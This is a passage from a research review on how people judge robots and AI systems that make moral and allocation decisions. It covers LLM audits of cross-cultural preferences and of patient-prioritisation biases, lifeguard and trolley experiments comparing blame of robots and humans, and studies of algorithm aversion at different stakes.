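Whoever has to wait is harmed, for example by failing the course or being delayed a day. The researchers gave the stories to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four versions of the instructions and ran each combination 100 times, collecting 57,600 decisions.

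The yardstick was how strongly people in each country had preferred to spare the larger, younger or higher-status group in the car crashes. Scores run from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. On sparing the larger group, Japan scores 0 and the United States 0.68. People in all four countries, including Japan, leaned towards sparing the larger, younger and higher-status groups, so the scores reflect only differences in the strength of that preference.

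Ng and Kasneci tested whether the models put the countries in the right order, because the scores are not percentages of people and can't be used to calculate how many would agree with a robot. For example, a model puts the United States and Japan in the right order if it helps the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one. They subtracted the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divided by the total, including ties. A result of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means there is no relation between the models' order and the right one.

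Over 864 pairs, the four models scored 0.086 overall. Mistral Large scored 0.315, and the other three scored between -0.051 and 0.069. Naming the country in the instructions did not raise scores on average. Describing how people there tend to choose raised the overall score to 0.319, but those descriptions drew on the same crash data used to score the models, so they gave the models part of the answer.

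Many of the low scores came from ties. In 52% of the combinations of model, story, country and instructions, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. GPT-4o did not distinguish between countries in 40 of its 48 combinations on "many or few".

Such uniform answers do poorly on this test but don't necessarily lower verdict agreement, since a single answer can match the majority in all four countries. By the researchers' counts, the models favoured the side that crash respondents tended to spare in 69% to 73% of the combinations. This is the audit's closest measure to a rate of agreement, but it compares the models with the direction of a country's preference, not with individual people.

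The differences between models are harder to defend. In the American stories about status, DeepSeek R1 put the higher-status person first 3% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90% of the time. GPT-4o often helped the homeless patient before the chief executive in every run, and often rebooked the celebrity before the ordinary traveller in every run. Who gets help first could therefore depend on which model a hospital or airline buys.

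### Why crash preferences are a weak stand-in

People's views on car crashes may not carry over to tutoring or care. Someone who would have a car spare five strangers instead of two might still want a tutor to start with the two students who are furthest behind. The crash data contain nothing about who needs help most, while some of the robot stories mix need with age, such as the one about an older adult with chronic needs. Unlike a car in a crash, a tutor can also help the other group the next day.

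Ng and Kasneci acknowledge this danger, which they call a "portability trap". They assume only that the order of the countries carries over, and say they cannot confirm even that. Asking people in the four countries about the nine stories would test this assumption and give real agreement rates.

Each combination of trade-off and setting was also tested with only one story, so the results for age in care cover just one child and one grandparent. The larger, younger or higher-status option always came first, and models can strongly favour the first option. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest made 30,618 choices between patients in October 2025 and picked the first patient listed 76.6% of the time.

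Ng and Kasneci tried to allow for this by lowering every rate by five or ten points. The order of the countries stayed the same, but subtracting the same amount from every country could hardly have changed it. If their models had a similar tendency, the figure of 69% to 73% is too high.

### An intensive-care case

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, compared ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Iranians who speak both Persian and English. One of their cases includes both an allocation dilemma and a sacrificial one. A hospital can move five badly injured patients into intensive care, which denies a place to an elderly woman, who then dies. It can instead save the five with the organs of a comatose patient who will never wake up, or it can do nothing. In an earlier study, people had read the case in one of their two languages and rated how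 moral each option was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

| Option | Rated 5 to 7, in Persian | Rated 5 to 7, in English | ChatGPT's rating | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the five into intensive care | 48% | 38% | 4 | 5 |
| Use the comatose patient's organs | 43% | 54% | 1 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 1% | 2% | 1 | 1 |

The models' ratings for moving the five into intensive care were close to the average human rating. ChatGPT gave 4 and the other model gave 5, while people averaged about 4.4 in Persian and 3.9 in English. But people's ratings were spread over the whole scale, and only about one in five people gave the same rating as ChatGPT. Both models were far stricter than most people about taking the organs. Readers of the English version even rated taking the organs higher on average than moving the five into intensive care, the reverse of what Foot's distinction between injuring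 and failing to aid would suggest.

These ratings measure approval rather than how often people and the models reach the same verdict, and the models' ratings may soon be out of date. When the researchers tried later versions, ChatGPT 5 matched ChatGPT 4's answers 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 71% of the time.

### Asking people whether they agree

No published study appears to have shown people a robot's allocation of a scarce good and asked whether they agree with it, so there is no direct agreement rate. Researchers have mostly collected people's own choices and compared them with a machine's afterwards, or asked for ratings of something else. For instance, *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* asked how much blame a robot deserved for its advice.

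*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) is the closest study, though it involved pictures rather than patients. People matched images with keywords and then learned what two robots had chosen. Their first answers matched both robots in 24% of trials, one robot in 57%, and neither in 18.5%. When both robots disagreed with them, people switched to the robots' answer 23% of the time.

That switching suggests that asking people whether they agree with the robot would give a different figure from comparing their own choices with the robot's. Some people who would have given the dose to Vera might say they agree with the robot once they learn that it chose Tom. Others might object because a machine made the choice. A good study would record people's own choices first, then show them the robot's choices and ask whether they agree, and report both rates.

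### The same answer, with less doubt or for other reasons

A model can give the majority's answer every time without showing that people are divided. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 medical dilemmas, some about organ transplants and critical care, to 25 American physicians and to 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. The models' recommendations varied no more on the dilemmas that split the physicians than on the others.

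This consistency does not reduce verdict agreement, because always choosing the majority's answer matches the most people. But a doctor who sees only the model's recommendation cannot tell whether people split 55–45 or 95–5. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends that models show several defensible choices and how common each one is. A model could then keep the majority's answer and still report the disagreement.

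A model's choice can also match people's choice but depend on factors that people would reject. Gandhi and Balas told their model that the two patients had identical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and gave it no option to choose at random. After adjusting for the order of the patients, they found that the model chose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise similar white patient 81% of the time, and a patient with a high-status job over a service worker 30% of the time. Some people might defend giving priority to disadvantaged patients, but a doctor who agreed with one of the model's choices would not have known that race or occupation had influenced it, because the model returned only a choice and two priority scores.

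The reasons behind a choice matter when the details of a case change. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, people's answers hardly depended on whether the patient had known that their habit could damage their kidneys. Models without extended reasoning favoured the other patient 37% of the time when the patient had known, and 13% when the patient had neither known nor had an easy way to find out. A comparison of people and models that used only patients who knew the risk would not have shown this difference.

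The same could happen with Vera and Tom. Suppose one robot gives Tom the dose because he has better odds, and another gives it to him because his name comes first on the ward's list. Their agreement rates will be identical until someone sorts the list by surname and Vera moves to the top.

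## Do people judge an allocation differently when a robot makes it or the story is told differently?

People tend to judge a robot more harshly than a human for a choice they dislike, and about equally for one they approve of. In the experiments closest to the case of Vera and Tom, people usually rated the robot between half a point and three quarters of a point worse than the human on a seven-point scale. Whom the rescuer saved affected the ratings much more than whether the rescuer was a robot.

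Researchers have mostly tested whether people judge robots and humans differently by using sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Only the boat rescues and one study of scarce resources, both described first, are about allocation. The experiments on inaction, on robots' appearance and on their programmers mostly use runaway trains and similar stories, so their results may not hold when a robot must choose which of two patients gets the only dose.

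### A fisherman or two drunk motorboaters

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports seven experiments and a web survey about a rescue on the water. Two drunk people crash their motorboat into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water, some distance apart. A lifeguard, who is either a human or a robot, has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. Like Vera and Tom's case, this is an allocation dilemma. The lifeguard saves somebody in every version. In the trolley problem, the option that saves fewer people is to do nothing, so people who object to that option may be objecting only to the robot's inaction.

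In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults each read one version of the story and rated five statements about the decision, such as "The decision is morally acceptable", from 1 to 7. When the lifeguard was a robot, they rated saving the fisherman about one point higher than saving the two motorboaters. When the lifeguard was human, the gap was 0.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. So these readers wanted the robot to save the innocent man, even though one more person would die, but had no clear preference about what a human should do.

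Two similar experiments with visitors to a Helsinki library, 186 in one and 266 in the other, also found that people were harder on a robot for saving the motorboaters. None of the three experiments is strong evidence on its own. If people judged both lifeguards alike, a result like any one of these would still turn up about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% cutoff.

In a fourth experiment, with 446 people, there was only one motorboater, so either choice saved one life. People strongly preferred saving the fisherman, and they judged humans and robots about equally. The researchers suggest that when a choice seems obvious, people may judge it the same way whoever makes it. The researchers also varied the motorboater's apparent social status. People approved of saving the fisherman slightly more, by 0.43 points, when the drunk motorboater had high status, but his guilt affected their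 judgments far more than his status did.

In a much larger web survey that began in April 2020, the Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio asked visitors to its website how acceptable each rescue would be if a robot made it, and about 19,000 answered. On average, they rated saving the fisherman 6.32 out of 7 and saving the drunk motorboaters 2.94. When a motor failure had caused the crash and nobody was to blame, the averages were 4.93 for the fisherman and 5.10 for the motorboaters. The survey had no version with a human lifeguard, so it can't show whether people judge a robot's choice differently from a human's.

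It does show how approval differs from verdict agreement. In the version with the motor failure, about 56% of respondents rated saving the fisherman above the midpoint of the scale, and about 62% did so for saving the two motorboaters. These figures add up to 118%, so at least about 18% of respondents must have rated both choices above the midpoint. More than half the public could therefore approve of a robot's decision whichever choice it made, even though at most one of the two choices could match what more than half would choose themselves.

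### When everyone was drunk, or no one was

The last three experiments were larger, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. This time each participant read about one lifeguard, either a human or an android, and rated both possible rescues. In two experiments, either the fisherman or the motorboaters were drunk. One of these had 912 participants from English-speaking countries, and the other had 811 Czech volunteers. In the third experiment, with another 915 English speakers, either everyone or no one was drunk.

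The table shows how much lower the android's rating for acceptability was than the human's for the same rescue.

| Participants | Who was drunk | Whom the lifeguard saved | Android's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | Fisherman | Fisherman | 0.69 |
| English speakers | Motorboaters | Motorboaters | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Czechs | Fisherman | Fisherman | 0.76 |
| Czechs | Motorboaters | Motorboaters | 0.40 |
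| English speakers | Everyone or no one | Fisherman | 0.49 |
| English speakers | Everyone or no one | Motorboaters | 0.05 (could be chance) |

When only one side was drunk, people wanted the lifeguard to save the sober side, whether that was one person or two. They marked the android down most when it saved a drunk fisherman and left two sober people to drown, which meant saving fewer people and favoring the one to blame. When both sides were equally to blame or equally innocent, people preferred saving two and marked the android down for saving only one. This was the opposite of the first experiment, where they marked the robot down for saving two.

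These penalties are modest. For the drunk fisherman, the 0.69-point penalty is a *d* of about 0.25, which means a randomly chosen reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the android version about 57% of the time. By comparison, saving the guilty side instead of the innocent one lowered the rating by 2.32 points among the same participants.

The researchers conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever moral standard stands out most in a situation. Across their pooled experiments, robots scored clearly lower than humans for saving the guilty (effect size 0.29) but not for saving the innocent (0.06). The researchers also think that people wanted to protect the innocent more than to punish the guilty. When all three people were drunk, participants still preferred that a lifeguard save two of them rather than "punish" those two by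 saving the fisherman.

This account fits the ratings, but it explains results more easily than it predicts them. In the last experiment, the researchers expected participants to give the worst score to a lifeguard who saved a drunk fisherman while two other drunk people drowned. Participants instead gave it to the android that saved a sober fisherman while two other sober people drowned. The account also doesn't explain why people give robots less leeway than humans.

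*Innocence over utilitarianism* describes an earlier nursing experiment in which people also objected to a particular decision by a robot, not to every decision a robot made. They judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force, but when the nurse refused to do so, they judged the robot at least as favourably as the human.

If this pattern holds for hospitals, people should approve of a robot almost as much as a doctor when it makes the choice most people would make, but judge it more harshly than a doctor when it sides with the minority. The prediction is less clear for Vera and Tom, because no single standard stands out. People might be especially hard on a robot that goes against their own standard, whether that is urgency, which favors Vera, or the odds of recovery, which favor Tom.

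*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports a study by Kneer and Viehoff (2025) in which people were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit when sharing out scarce resources than to say that a human should. So people might be disappointed if a robot gave Tom the dose because of his better odds, even if they would accept the same choice from a doctor, and they might approve more of a coin toss by a robot than by a doctor.

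### Acting or standing by

Research on sacrificial dilemmas at first seemed to suggest the opposite, that people favor robots that save the most lives. In the standard story, a train in a coal mine has no brakes and is about to crash into a wall, killing the four miners on board. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner who can't hear it coming.

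In 2015, researchers reported that Americans blamed a robot more than a human for leaving the train on its course. They also reported that people expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed data from one of the original experiments and found that 73.5% of people had called switching the train permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human. With only 127 participants, that gap could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that people expected the two to act differently.

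The result on blame has held up better, though not in its original form. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) describes three further experiments, this time with drawings of the human, the robot or a stationary AI system. In the first, with 633 participants, people blamed the human more for switching the train than for standing by, and blamed a mechanical-looking robot slightly more for standing by. In the second, with 941 participants, people blamed both the robot and the human more for switching. In the third, with 423 participants, the agent had to open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the track, and the original pattern partly returned.

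Komatsu and his co-authors then tested whether the effect holds in Japan, where an earlier study by Komatsu had not found it. Their first experiment used the switch story with Japanese participants, and their second compared Japanese students with American adults on the chute story. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave 195 undergraduates a classic trolley problem with either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" at the switch.

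The table gives the average blame in each case, with higher numbers for more blame.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human stands by | Machine acts | Machine stands by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third, with drawings | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
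| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |

In all six rows, people blamed the machine more than the human for standing by, although the gap was under five points in two of them. For acting, the machine received much less blame than the human in the experiments by Malle and Scheutz, about the same in those by Komatsu and his co-authors, and more in the one by Zhang and her co-authors. People blamed the machine more for standing by than for acting in only two of the six rows.

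Other results are consistent with this reading. Chen and Xie describe thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues, published in 2025, which found that people hold humans and robots to similar standards in such dilemmas but blame humans less for doing nothing. The difference is small enough that a single sample can miss it. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, Japanese participants clearly blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant among the Americans alone.

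The type of dilemma also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave 194 other students the footbridge version, in which someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a person onto the track. These students judged the human and the AI alike, and blamed both more for pushing than for not pushing. In a third experiment, 236 students read both stories. They found the AI's behaviour in the trolley story less permissible than the human's but, unlike the first group, did not blame the AI more overall.

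Describing the same act in different words can remove the difference between how people judge a robot and a human. In the first experiment by Malle and Scheutz, half the participants read that the agent might "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read that it might "direct the train toward the single miner". Participants judged the mechanical robot differently from the human only after reading the first phrase.

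One explanation for the extra blame is that people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate to kill someone, but find it harder to imagine a robot hesitating. Another is that people wonder why anyone gave the job to a robot that does nothing.

Neither explanation is much help with Vera and Tom, because a robot that gave the dose to no one would protect nobody and let both patients die. A closer comparison is a robot that leaves a drip with the patient who already has it, even though moving it to someone else would probably save a life. People may blame the robot for this more than they would blame a nurse. But Buckwalter and Peterson found that Americans preferred to leave resources with the patients who had them, so people might also prefer that the robot leave the drip where it is.

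### What the robot looks like

A story that mentions only "a robot" leaves readers to picture one for themselves. Komatsu and colleagues showed participants six pictures and asked which was closest to the robot they had imagined. Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did, and about one in ten Americans had not pictured any particular robot. These differences could matter because several experiments suggest that a robot's looks affect people's judgments.

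Malle and Scheutz showed some participants a drawing of a mechanical robot and others a drawing of a humanoid one, with the same text. In the first experiment, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for standing by than for switching the train. They blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for standing by than for switching, and they also blamed the human less for standing by. The researchers concluded that a humanlike appearance leads people to judge a robot as they would a person. But the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant, so the conclusion relies on a pattern across experiments, and one experiment did not reproduce that pattern.

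Looking human can also make people judge a robot more harshly. Many people feel uneasy when they see something that looks almost human, an effect called the uncanny valley. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) tested whether this unease extends to moral judgments. They showed each participant, 150 in Finland and 398 online, one of four faces next to a set of sacrificial dilemmas. The faces were those of a man, Honda's robot Asimo, the android from the film *I, Robot*, and a blend of that android and a human. Participants then rated how moral the character's choices were.

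In both experiments, people rated the two eerie characters lower than the man and Asimo for the same choices, whether the character sacrificed one person to save others or refused to. They judged Asimo, which is clearly a robot, much as they judged the man.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), a follow-up with 624 participants, found a different pattern using whole-body photographs of four real robots and a human. People again rated the two creepiest robots lower than a human or a pleasant-looking robot when they sacrificed someone to save others, but rated the creepy ones higher when the robots refused. Much of this effect came from the second creepiest robot rather than the creepiest, so creepiness alone does not explain it.

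The researchers suggest that the earlier experiments may have missed this reversal because they showed only faces and had fewer participants. In a second experiment, 221 library visitors in Finland saw computer-made faces that ranged from human to robot, and the faces made no clear difference. But those faces had not reliably made people uneasy in earlier research, so this result shows only that a robotic-looking face is not enough to produce the effect. How moral people found a decision also depended far more on the decision itself than on who made it.

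Among these experiments, only the boat rescues show how a robot's appearance affects people's judgments in an allocation dilemma, and they used descriptions instead of pictures. In one library experiment, the robot was either an android that could think for itself like a human or a flying drone that only followed its programming. People disapproved more when the android saved the drunk motorboaters than when the drone or a human did. The researchers then swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think for itself and the android only followed its programming. This time people judged both robots more harshly than the human. A humanlike body and a humanlike mind may therefore each make people stricter, but the experiments averaged fewer than 50 people per version, too few to separate the two effects well.

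A robot's looks can affect approval, but the evidence is too mixed to say which looks would help in a choice between patients. The results for Asimo and the simple drone suggest that a hospital might do better with a robot that looks like a machine, but in Malle and Scheutz's results, the mechanical robot was the one people judged differently from a human. The studies are also hard to compare because some measured how much blame the robot deserved and others measured how moral its decision was.

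### Mentioning the programmers

Robots act on instructions that people wrote or training that people designed, but most of these stories never mention those people. In August 2025, Chen and Xie tested how mentioning them affects people's judgments. They gave 1,002 American adults the runaway mine train story and varied who made the choice. One group read about a repairman and another about a robot. A third group read about the same robot but was also told that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last group read the same story as the third but judged the engineers instead of the robot.

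Every participant answered two yes-or-no questions, on whether switching the train was permissible and whether the repairman, robot or engineers should do it. In the version with engineers, the questions were about programming the robot to switch the train.

| Who is judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
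| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally, but support fell by roughly ten percentage points when the story mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot. The second question comes close to measuring verdict agreement: 78.7% of people thought the robot should switch the train when the story left out the engineers, compared with 68.3% when it included them, though the train, the miners and the robot's choice were the same.

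The researchers interpret this as a shift from counting lives towards following rules. That describes the direction fairly but may overstate the size of the change, since most people in every group still favoured switching the train. The gap is also clearest between the programmed robot and the robot whose programmers go unmentioned. The programmed robot scored lower than the repairman on what it should do, but that difference could be due to chance.

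Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the drop. People might accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object when a company calmly makes it a rule in advance. Or they might object to giving a machine such a choice, and mentioning engineers might remind them that somebody decided to give it one. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. It does mean that a company may get different answers depending on whether it asks the public what its robot should do or what its engineers should program the robot to do.

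People might object to a robot allocating scarce medicine because they dislike turning a tragic exception into a policy, or because they dislike machines making such choices. Hospitals already use standing rules to decide who gets organs and ventilators, so the first objection may be weaker when engineers program those rules into a robot, but the second would be just as strong. An experiment could separate the two by comparing how people judge a robot and a doctor who follow the same written hospital rule.

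The answers also show that people distinguish between whether an act is permissible and whether it should happen. Of the 333 people who said switching the train was impermissible, 89 said it should happen anyway. They may have felt that killing the miner would be wrong but letting four others die would be worse. Someone could feel the same about denying Vera the dose. If researchers asked only whether the robot's choice was permissible, they would count this person as disagreeing with the robot, even though the person thinks it should have made that choice.

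### People who reject the question

Some participants object to judging the robot at all. They write that a robot has no conscience, that it only follows its program, or that the blame belongs to whoever made it. In the experiments by Malle and Scheutz, 12% to 17% of participants rejected the machine as a target of moral judgment when asked whether its decision was morally wrong, and 23% to 36% did so when asked how much blame it deserved.

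These objections are less common in Japan. In the chute experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 18.7% of Japanese participants who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment, compared with 25.1% of Americans. In both countries, far more people rejected the robot when explaining their answers about blame than when explaining whether the act was permissible. This makes sense, because a person can say what a machine should be allowed to do without thinking it can be guilty of anything.

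People who reject the idea of blaming a robot still have to give some answer, and it can distort the results. Many set the blame scale to zero, which looks the same as forgiving the robot. In the first experiment by Malle and Scheutz, participants who saw a single drawing seemed to blame the mechanical robot less than the human (averages of 27.8 and 38.7). The difference disappeared once the researchers removed the people who had rejected the robot as a target of blame, so at least some of the apparent leniency was a refusal to answer the question.

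Removing these people creates a different problem, because the groups that random assignment made alike may no longer be alike. Only people who read about a robot can object that a machine can't be blamed, so the researchers remove people only from the robot groups. Those who remain in these groups find it reasonable to blame robots. Before comparing blame, Komatsu and colleagues left out everyone who had rejected the robot, which may have raised the robot's averages in the table above. Malle and Scheutz reported their results both with and without these people, so readers can see how much removing them matters.

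Yes-or-no questions can hide the objection that robots lack moral agency. Chen and Xie asked participants to explain their answers and used an AI model to sort the explanations by theme. This objection appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed robot, but in none about the repairman. If all the additional objectors to the programmed robot answered that switching the train was impermissible, they would account for about half of the fall in approval of switching from 71.1% to 61.8%. Some of the apparent change of mind about killing one miner to save four could therefore be an objection to letting a robot decide.

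The same confusion could arise over the dose. Suppose 100 people read that a doctor gave it to Tom and another 100 read that a robot did, and in each group 65 would have chosen Tom themselves. All 65 in the doctor's group call the decision right, but 15 of the 65 in the robot's group call it wrong because they think no machine should choose between patients. The researchers would report 65% approval for the doctor and 50% for the robot, even though the same share of each group would have given Tom the dose. A reader might wrongly conclude that people want robots to follow different principles. A separate question about who should make the decision would have shown that the gap came from objections to a machine choosing.

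## Does agreement depend on how much is at stake?

People more strongly prefer that a human decide when lives are at stake than in everyday matters. Once a human or a machine has made a choice, people judge it mainly by whether they agree with it. In one large experiment on allocating goods, people penalized algorithms more when the goods were non-essential than when they were essential, which seems to contradict the first finding. Both results can be true because the researchers asked different questions and compared the machine with different alternatives.

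### Who should decide when someone may die?

In May 2026, the psychologists Armbruster and Strobel reported on two samples, of 162 and 247 people, who considered four life-or-death dilemmas and four everyday ones. People preferred that a human decide when lives were at stake, but were open to either a human or a machine deciding in the everyday dilemmas.

The second half of that result is less certain. A percentage close to half has a margin of error of about eight points in a sample of 162 and about six in a sample of 247. If 55% of the public wanted a human to settle everyday dilemmas, samples of this size could easily fail to show that majority.

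Life-or-death dilemmas differ from everyday ones in more than the stakes. The loss is permanent, and few readers have faced such a choice. With only four stories of each kind, it is hard to tell which difference made people want a human to decide. A cleaner test would keep the same story and change only what the patients stand to lose. For example, Vera and Tom could need the dose for a fatal infection in one version and for an itchy rash in the other.

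In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of stakes with a framing experiment, which examines whether people choose differently when a decision is described differently. The more serious the consequences, the more often people showed algorithm aversion. If the algorithm is the better decider, this pattern leads to more mistakes in serious cases. Suppose an algorithm reads 90 scans in 100 correctly and a doctor reads 85. A hospital that trusts the algorithm with sprained wrists but not with tumours will read five more wrist scans in every hundred correctly, but will miss out on the same improvement for tumours.

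Armbruster and Strobel also found that the same kind of moral choice by participants predicted a stronger wish for a human to decide in one set of dilemmas but a weaker wish in the other.

This reversal is hard to explain with the simplest theory, which is that people want a decider who will choose as they would. People generally expect machines to be utilitarian. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which reports four studies with 2,604 people in all, found that people expect this of AI systems that give moral advice. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, similarly found that people think algorithms are more likely than humans to maximise some measured outcome. If the simplest theory were a full explanation, someone who makes utilitarian choices would lean towards the machine in both kinds of dilemma, and someone who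 follows rules would lean towards the human in both.

People may expect a machine to behave differently in everyday matters than in emergencies. They might imagine a hospital robot trying to save the most lives in an emergency, but turning a family away because visiting hours ended five minutes ago. A person who cares more about results than rules would then switch from preferring the robot in the emergency to preferring a nurse at the door. Researchers could test this by asking people what they expect the machine to choose in each dilemma.

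People who agree with a machine once may not want it to make decisions. In research on moral advice, people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

### Judging a choice already made

In earlier work on approval, the same research group (Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues, 2024) showed people what a human or an artificial agent had done in a moral dilemma and measured how much they blamed and trusted the agent. In one online study, 491 people judged four life-or-death dilemmas. In the other, 490 people judged four dilemmas with substantial but non-fatal consequences. In each dilemma, the agent either acted or did nothing.

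People blamed agents more in the life-or-death dilemmas, and more for acting than for doing nothing. They trusted agents more when the agents did nothing, but trust did not depend on whether lives were at stake. The two kinds of dilemma came from separate studies, so the difference in blame could partly reflect who took part or which stories the researchers chose.

The best predictor of both blame and trust, for human and machine agents alike, was whether participants agreed with the agent's choice and thought it appropriate. This may be the group's most useful result for the question of whether people agree with robots, because it links people's view of a choice to their view of whoever made it. But the strong link is partly a matter of what blame means, since someone who thinks a choice was wrong will usually blame whoever made it.

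On average, people blamed humans more than artificial agents, but they also trusted humans more. Many may have thought that a machine can't deserve blame, as some participants in the mine train experiments did.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. According to a commentary on Armbruster and colleagues, people rated the actions of humans and machines as equally appropriate overall, but in life-or-death dilemmas women were more likely to endorse a harmful act for the greater good when a machine carried it out than when a human did.

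*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* found an even closer link between people's own choices and their approval of an AI's choices. In the study, 34 people made choices in car-crash dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine and rated how acceptable the AI's decisions were. They gave much higher ratings when the AI had made the same choice they had. The average gap in ratings was more than three times the standard deviation of the individual gaps, so almost every participant probably rated the AI higher when it agreed with them.

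A robot's approval rating should therefore follow its verdict agreement fairly closely, whether the stakes are high or low. But the two measures are not the same, because some respondents to the boat survey approved of both possible rescues.

### Five goods and five ways to share them out

Unlike those studies, *Resource Allocation by Algorithms: People Prefer Almost Any Alternative* (*AI and Society*, 2026) set out to compare goods. Its experiment, with more than 1,400 participants, covered all 25 combinations of five goods and five ways of allocating them, one of which was an algorithm. The researchers could therefore check whether people's view of the algorithm, compared with the other methods, depended on the good.

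The algorithm ranked near the bottom of the five methods. People also penalised algorithms more when the good was non-essential than when it was essential, which suggests that higher stakes do not always make people warier of machines.

The algorithm did poorly partly because people did not understand it. Anyone can follow a queue or a lottery, and most people think they know roughly how an official or a doctor reaches a decision. An algorithm that weighs twenty facts about each applicant is harder to picture. But people may confuse not understanding a method with not liking it. The best way to separate the two would be to explain the algorithm to a random half of the participants and see whether their ratings rise.

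Poor understanding alone would explain why the penalty changed with the good only if people understood the algorithm less well when the good was non-essential. But they might also mind their confusion more in those cases. If a town has 50 spare concert tickets and 200 people who want them, a draw takes a minute and everyone can see that it was fair, so residents may wonder why the town needs an algorithm. Most people do not think allocating a ventilator is that simple, so they may forgive a complicated method more readily.

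### How both results can be true

The two studies differ in every feature that matters for comparing them.

| | Armbruster and Strobel | *Resource Allocation by Algorithms* |
|---|---|---|
| What people considered | Who should decide a moral dilemma | How to allocate a good |
| Alternative to the machine | A human | Four other methods |
| Higher stakes | Someone may die | The good is essential |
| Lower stakes | The dilemma is an everyday one | The good is non-essential |
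| Where the machine did worse | At higher stakes | At lower stakes |

Two studies could get opposite results just because they ask different questions. Suppose 100 people rate a human and an algorithm from 1 to 7 as deciders for two tasks. For allocating a scarce drug, all 100 rate the human one point higher. For allocating concert tickets, 50 rate the human four points higher and 50 rate the algorithm one point higher. On average, the algorithm is rated 1 point lower than the human for the drug and 1.5 points lower for the tickets, so a study of ratings would find more aversion to the algorithm at low stakes. If a study instead asked the same people to choose between the two, all of them would choose the human for the drug but only half would for the tickets, so it would find more aversion at high stakes.

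The alternatives matter as well, because a penalty is a gap between two ratings and either rating can move. In this invented example, people think equally well of the algorithm in both cases:

| | Scarce drug | Concert tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the other methods | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Rating of the algorithm | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Penalty for the algorithm | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty triples only because the other methods seem worse for the drug. Ratings of a method can shift this much. Buckwalter and Peterson's participants rated arrival order much lower when lifesaving resources were short than when there was enough for everyone. People may dislike every way of allocating a vital good that some patients must go without, which leaves less room to rate an algorithm below the other methods.

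The studies also defined "high stakes" differently. One standard was whether someone could die, and another was whether the good was essential. Losing a home could count as low stakes by the first standard, because nobody dies that day, and as high stakes by the second, because housing is essential. In the earlier studies by Armbruster and colleagues, even the low-stakes dilemmas had substantial consequences. People might be most averse to machines when the stakes are very low and an algorithm seems pointless, or very high and it seems too dangerous, and least averse in between. In that case, each study would have measured a different part of the same curve.

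The available evidence favours the explanation based on the question and the alternatives. When Filiz and colleagues measured algorithm aversion, they found the same pattern as Armbruster and Strobel. Asking about the decider and asking about the decisions can also give opposite answers, even in the same study. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment on sharing out money, more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decider, yet participants regarded the decisions made by humans more favourably.

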